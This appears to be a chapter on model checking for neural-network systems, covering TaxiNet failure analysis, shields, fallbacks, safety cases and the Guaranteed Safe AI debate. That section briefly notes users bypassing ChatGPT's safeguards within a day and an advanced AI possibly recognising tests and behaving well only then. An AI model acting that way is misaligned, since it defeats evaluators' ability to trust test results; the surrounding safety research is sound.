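The clearest field use is in robotics. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a long-term project that put mobile robots in everyday environments such as offices and care homes. The robots' control software repeatedly ran multi-objective model checking on an MDP as the map of the building changed. In another project, underwater vehicles collected data from sensor networks, using a planning system based on probabilistic model checking. The resulting policies outperformed existing hand-designed ones in a real-world trial.

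In these projects, the model checker helped choose the robot's actions. Planning needs much less accuracy than certification, because the planner only has to rank the options correctly. Suppose the model gives two routes success probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, while the true values are 0.80 and 0.70. The robot still picks the better route, but it fails four times as often as predicted, which a regulator who had accepted a 5% failure probability could not tolerate.

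The underwater trial is good evidence that the plans worked better than the alternatives. To support an estimated failure rate, the operators would have to record the predicted probability for each mission and compare the predictions with the outcomes over many missions, including some in the conditions where the vehicles are most likely to fail.

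## Checking a reported probability and acting on it

Suppose a developer reports that a system containing a neural network has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. An assessor, such as a regulator or an independent engineer, must decide whether to believe the number and whether it is low enough. If it is too high, the developer must change the system or restrict its use.

### Questions for the developer

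An assessor can ask these questions in order, since a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. What event does the number describe, from which starting states, over what time and in which conditions? "The network is 99.99% accurate" is a bad answer, because it gives an error rate per image and not a failure probability. A query that ignores a harmful outcome, such as a guard stopping an aircraft on an active runway, is also inadequate.
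2. What data lies behind each probability? The developer should have a source, a count and an interval for every one. A table of decimals without counts is a bad answer, and so are counts from images that engineers also used to train the network.
3. How does the model divide continuous quantities such as position, and what happens with a finer division? It is a bad sign if the developer tried only one bin width, or tried several and reported the lowest result.
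4. Why should errors at successive steps be independent? "We chose the test images at random" doesn't answer this, because a moving vehicle receives consecutive images, not random ones.
5. What probability do transitions have if they never occurred in the data? Zero is a bad answer unless the developer can prove that the transition is impossible.
6. Which numerical method produced the result, and did a second tool agree? "The default settings" is a bad answer if the default is ordinary value iteration, which can stop early and understate the risk.
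7. How well did the model predict new runs? A comparison with the records that supplied the model's probabilities is a bad answer. So is "no failures in 300 runs", which supports only a failure probability below 1%.

The assumption that errors are independent usually deserves the most time to check. In the earlier low-sun example, correlated errors made the true failure probability 61 times higher than the computed one, whereas allowing for limited test data raised TaxiNet's failure probability by less than 50%.

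### Comparing predictions with separate runs

Confirming a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 directly takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. But the same model predicts how often more common events happen, and those predictions take far fewer runs to check. The developer records the predicted frequency of one such event, then carries out new runs and counts how often it happens.

For example, the two-step TaxiNet model predicts that a centred aircraft turns off its line in 39% of first steps, and that about 1% of runs end in a heading failure. In 1,000 new runs, a team should therefore see about 357 to 417 wrong first turns and about 4 to 16 heading failures. If they saw 390 wrong first turns but 30 heading failures, the average error rates would be about right, and errors in successive images would probably be correlated.

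A model can predict a common event correctly and still be wrong about the later steps towards the failure. Suppose it predicts a near miss in 2% of car journeys and a crash in one near miss out of 200, which together give the 1 in 10,000. Counting about 100 near misses in 5,000 journeys would support the first figure but barely test the second, because the expected number of crashes is only 0.5. The team could test the second figure by staging near misses in a simulator or on a test track. About 600 without a crash would be enough, if the staged near misses resemble real ones.

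### Searching for failures the model rules out

A model can match random runs and still give zero probability to a failure that can happen. Engineers can look for such failures in a simulator by varying the conditions themselves or by using a program that steers the tests towards conditions that cause failures. A single such failure proves the model wrong. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed the dangerous conditions.

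In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used the VerifAI toolkit and the X-Plane flight simulator to search for failures of a version of TaxiNet. They found the kinds of failure that a small Markov chain can miss, but they did not use a model checker, so they did not test a computed probability. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. In more than 4,000 random runs, it met this requirement 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% it left the runway completely.

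Plotting the results against each condition revealed several causes. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. Performance was also erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's shadow, which moves across the camera's view after noon, and when they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. They also reran the failed cases using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run succeeded, which showed that the network's estimates had caused all the failures.

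The states of the TaxiNet Markov chain include only the aircraft's position across the runway and its heading, so they cannot represent any of these causes. An average error table would spread the errors from the crossing along the whole runway, where the aircraft would usually recover at the next correct estimate. In the simulator, these errors occur together and the aircraft leaves the runway. The stretch near the crossing contained 7.5% of the starting positions, so it could account for most of the 9.1%.

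That 9.1% applies only to the mix of conditions in the random runs. A directed search gives no failure probability unless the analyst corrects for the way it chose the tests. In a later experiment, VerifAI shifted its tests towards failures until 79% of the tests started between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, compared with 10% under random sampling. Developers who have a model can also direct the search at errors to which it assigns zero probability. For TaxiNet, they could look for images of an aircraft pointing left that the network classifies as pointing right.

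### Changing the network or the operating conditions

If the failure probability is too high, the most direct remedy is to improve the network or controller. Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on new images without enlarging the training set.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random, from varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
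| Spread evenly over varied conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Varied, with more from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Even the last version usually strayed several metres from the line at the crossing, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another attempt, the researchers trained the second version further on extra images of the crossing, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Fixing a known failure can therefore cause new ones elsewhere. Any retraining also means estimating the error rates and the failure probability again.

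Narrowing the operating conditions is often quicker. An operator could forbid the use of TaxiNet in the early morning and at runway crossings. A restriction lowers the failure probability only if it can be enforced. A clock and a map are enough to enforce these two, but a rule against strong shadows would need a reliable way to detect them. The developer also has to recompute the probability using only data from the permitted conditions.

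### Falling back on a simpler controller

A fallback is a simpler controller that takes over when the learned one can't be relied on. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) presents a fallback for a neural network that drives a car in a highway simulator. If the network's input or output is delayed, its action may suit a situation that has already passed. A switch therefore hands control to a rule-based controller when the delay exceeds a limit.

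The researchers modelled the switch as an MDP whose actions set the delay limit and choose the backup controller. They used model checking to find the mixture of settings that best balanced several goals. The table compares the network alone with the network and switch together. A time to collision or headway (the gap to the car in front) counts as "short" if it is below a threshold taken from the network's own driving, so the first figure in those columns never changes.

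| Average delay | Short time to collision | Short headway | Leaving the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 10.0% → 10.4% | 50.0% → 41.3% | 0.6% → 4.1% |
| 0.20 s | 10.0% → 4.0% | 50.0% → 22.0% | 11.5% → 17.2% |
| 0.30 s | 10.0% → 1.3% | 50.0% → 14.3% | 28.5% → 35.7% |

When delays are long, the switch makes a collision with the car in front much less likely, but it makes the car leave its lane more often at every delay. The rule-based controllers use only headway and time to collision, so they don't improve the steering. With an average delay of 0.10 seconds, the car is more than six times as likely to leave its lane and gains only a little headway. An assessor who checked only for collisions would approve the design and miss the higher risk of leaving the lane.

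For a delay of 0.20 seconds, model checking predicted 3.8%, 21.9% and 17.2% for the study's three measures, close to the simulated 4.0%, 22.0% and 17.2%. The model's probabilities came partly from the same simulator, so this agreement supports the calculation but doesn't show that the predictions would be accurate on a real road.

### Shields that block risky actions

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks those whose computed risk exceeds a limit. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a Python library, TempestPy, that computes shields from PRISM models and connects them to standard reinforcement learning software. It defines the risk of action a in state s as

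risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · x_min(s′), summed over all s′,

where x_min(s′) is the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s′ in the remaining steps. The formula therefore assumes that the system behaves as safely as possible after this one action.

In the earlier A/B example, the risks are 0.020 for A and 0.014 for B, so a limit of 0.015 blocks A. Both risks exceed a limit of 0.010. The shield then allows the less risky action, B, and the system fails with probability 0.014 despite the limit.

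The limit also applies to each action separately, so it doesn't cap the total risk of repeated actions. Suppose a robot can either wait safely or take a shortcut that causes a crash 5% of the time and otherwise returns it to where it started. The shortcut's risk is exactly 0.05, so a shield with that limit allows it every time. A robot that keeps taking the shortcut has a 99.4% chance of crashing within 100 attempts.

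Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by dividing a total risk allowance among the steps. For an allowance of 0.05 over 100 steps, each action may have a risk of up to 0.0005, and a backup policy takes over if the proposed action exceeds that limit. Their theorem also requires the backup policy's failure probability at the start to be below the total allowance.

These conditions are not quite sufficient. Suppose the first move is unavoidable and fails with probability 0.04, after which the backup policy is safe. The starting risk meets the 0.05 requirement, but the shield can still allow later steps to add nearly 0.05, for a total of almost 0.09. The developer can prevent this by requiring that the starting risk plus the step allowances be at most 0.05.

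In experiments on four small simulated tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli gave their shield and an older one, ProbShield, the exact transition probabilities.

| Task | Required probability of staying safe | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | 0.951 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 |

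Two of the eight results fall slightly short, but within the reported margins of error. RECREG also performed its tasks better than ProbShield in all four cases.

The guarantee is much harder to obtain when the shield has to learn the probabilities. The required number of visits to each pair of state and action grows in proportion to

(H/e)² · |S| · log(|A| · |S| / d),

where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, e is the permitted error in the computed risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and d is the chance that the guarantee fails. For 100 states, four actions, ten steps, an error of 0.01 and a d of 0.05, this is about 900 million visits to every pair, before multiplying by an unstated constant. The theorem gives a sufficient number and not a necessary one, but a real vehicle could not come close to it.

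A shield also needs the system's current state as input. In TempestPy, the user writes a function that translates the system's observations into states of the model. If a perception network supplies those observations, an error makes the shield check the wrong state. For example, if TaxiNet classifies an aircraft at the right-hand edge as centred, the shield allows any action that would be safe for a centred aircraft. The guarantee also assumes that the shield's lookahead is long enough to detect every danger, and that the system carries out the replacement action in time.

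Shields are usually large tables that are hard for an assessor to review. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) summarises them with small decision trees. The method classes a state as safe if every action is allowed, critical if only some are, dangerous if every action exceeds the limit, and unsafe if the failure has already happened. In one example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle. The first tree classes the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and the second allows only braking because the distance is below 5 metres. A further tree shows that if the vehicle keeps its speed for one more step, it will collide even if it then brakes. The trees were several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shields. They make a shield's rules easier to question, but they come from the same model as the shield and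 repeat any error in it.

### Using the number in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A failure probability can support one claim in that argument. A simple example is the mobile robot that Calinescu and colleagues studied, which waits whenever its network predicts a collision.

| Part of the argument | Content |
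|---|---|
| Claim | The probability of a collision with another moving agent is at most 0.1 per move between waypoints. |
| Evidence | The network missed 533 of 5,621 collision courses and raised 9,713 false alarms in 43,379 clear cases. |
| Upper limits, with 95% confidence in both together | Miss rate 0.103, false-alarm rate 0.228 |
| Result | The collision probability is at most 0.030. |
| Assumptions | Another agent is nearby with probability 0.8 and on a collision course with probability 0.25. Errors are independent from one look to the next. The test cases represent the site, and the robot always stops when told to. |

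The result comes from putting the two upper limits into the robot's formula, 0.2m / (0.8 + 0.2m − 0.6f). An assessor can then work out how wrong each assumption would have to be for the claim to fail. With the other values unchanged, the collision probability would reach 0.1 only if the probability of a collision course rose from 0.25 to 0.60, or if the miss rate rose to 0.37.

The safety case also needs evidence from the actual site, because all the test cases came from a simulator. With this margin, a small field test could be enough. If the network missed 20 of 100 real collision courses, twice its simulated rate, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 0.29, and the collision probability would still be only 0.08. The field test would also have to measure false alarms. Falling loads and collisions with shelves need separate claims.

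### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of argument to the most capable AI systems by giving them a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes how reliably the system meets the specification in the world model. An MDP, a PCTL formula and a model checker are a small example of all three, and Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL as one possible specification language.

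Their main argument is that testing cannot give enough confidence. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. An advanced system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. They argue that without a model of how the system affects the world, nobody can justify extending test results to unfamiliar situations.

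The central objection is that no adequate model of the world exists. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules. For example, whether an AI-designed DNA sequence is harmful depends on what it does in a human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared the knowledge needed to prove such a sequence harmless to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

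Harm is also hard to define. A commenter on Dickson's essay gives the example of a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The program's developers could prove that it behaves as they intended, but to prove that it harms nothing else, they would have to describe every way it could damage every other system.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that a model can include its own uncertainty. Nora Ammann, a co-author, develops this point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. For instance, a model doesn't have to predict a temperature exactly if it can correctly guarantee that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. Similarly, a checker could reject any virus with a protein that might let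 it enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This rule would also reject some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts for the sake of caution.

The disagreement is then about whether a cautious model can still be useful. In a comment on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader objects that a model of software has to distinguish safe code from code that exploits unknown bugs, because otherwise caution would mean never running any code. The aircraft collision-avoidance study had a small version of this problem. Its first bound was 1.0, which was useless, even though its environment was far simpler than a human body or the internet.

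Ammann also relies on run-time monitors, which would switch to a backup controller if observations stopped matching the model. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitors check for signs that it is wrong. A critic objected that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee. That goes too far, but it is fair to object to the word "guarantee" for a result that depends on the model being right.

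Another reply is to choose problems that don't require the hardest modelling. Steve Omohundro, also a co-author, suggests that a DNA synthesis machine should make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers would then have to prove only that nobody can bypass the list, although the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe. Ammann likewise considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and better suited to well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. Limiting the proposal to such problems makes it much more credible but leaves out many of the uses of advanced AI that worry people most.

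The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann, now its director, writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved that strand's £18 million budget into tools that help AI agents write and check formal proofs.

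The first applications are in cybersecurity, where engineers can analyse the code itself instead of a rough model of the physical world. An earlier American programme has already produced formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices are to follow as the tools improve. The programme ends in 2027. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.
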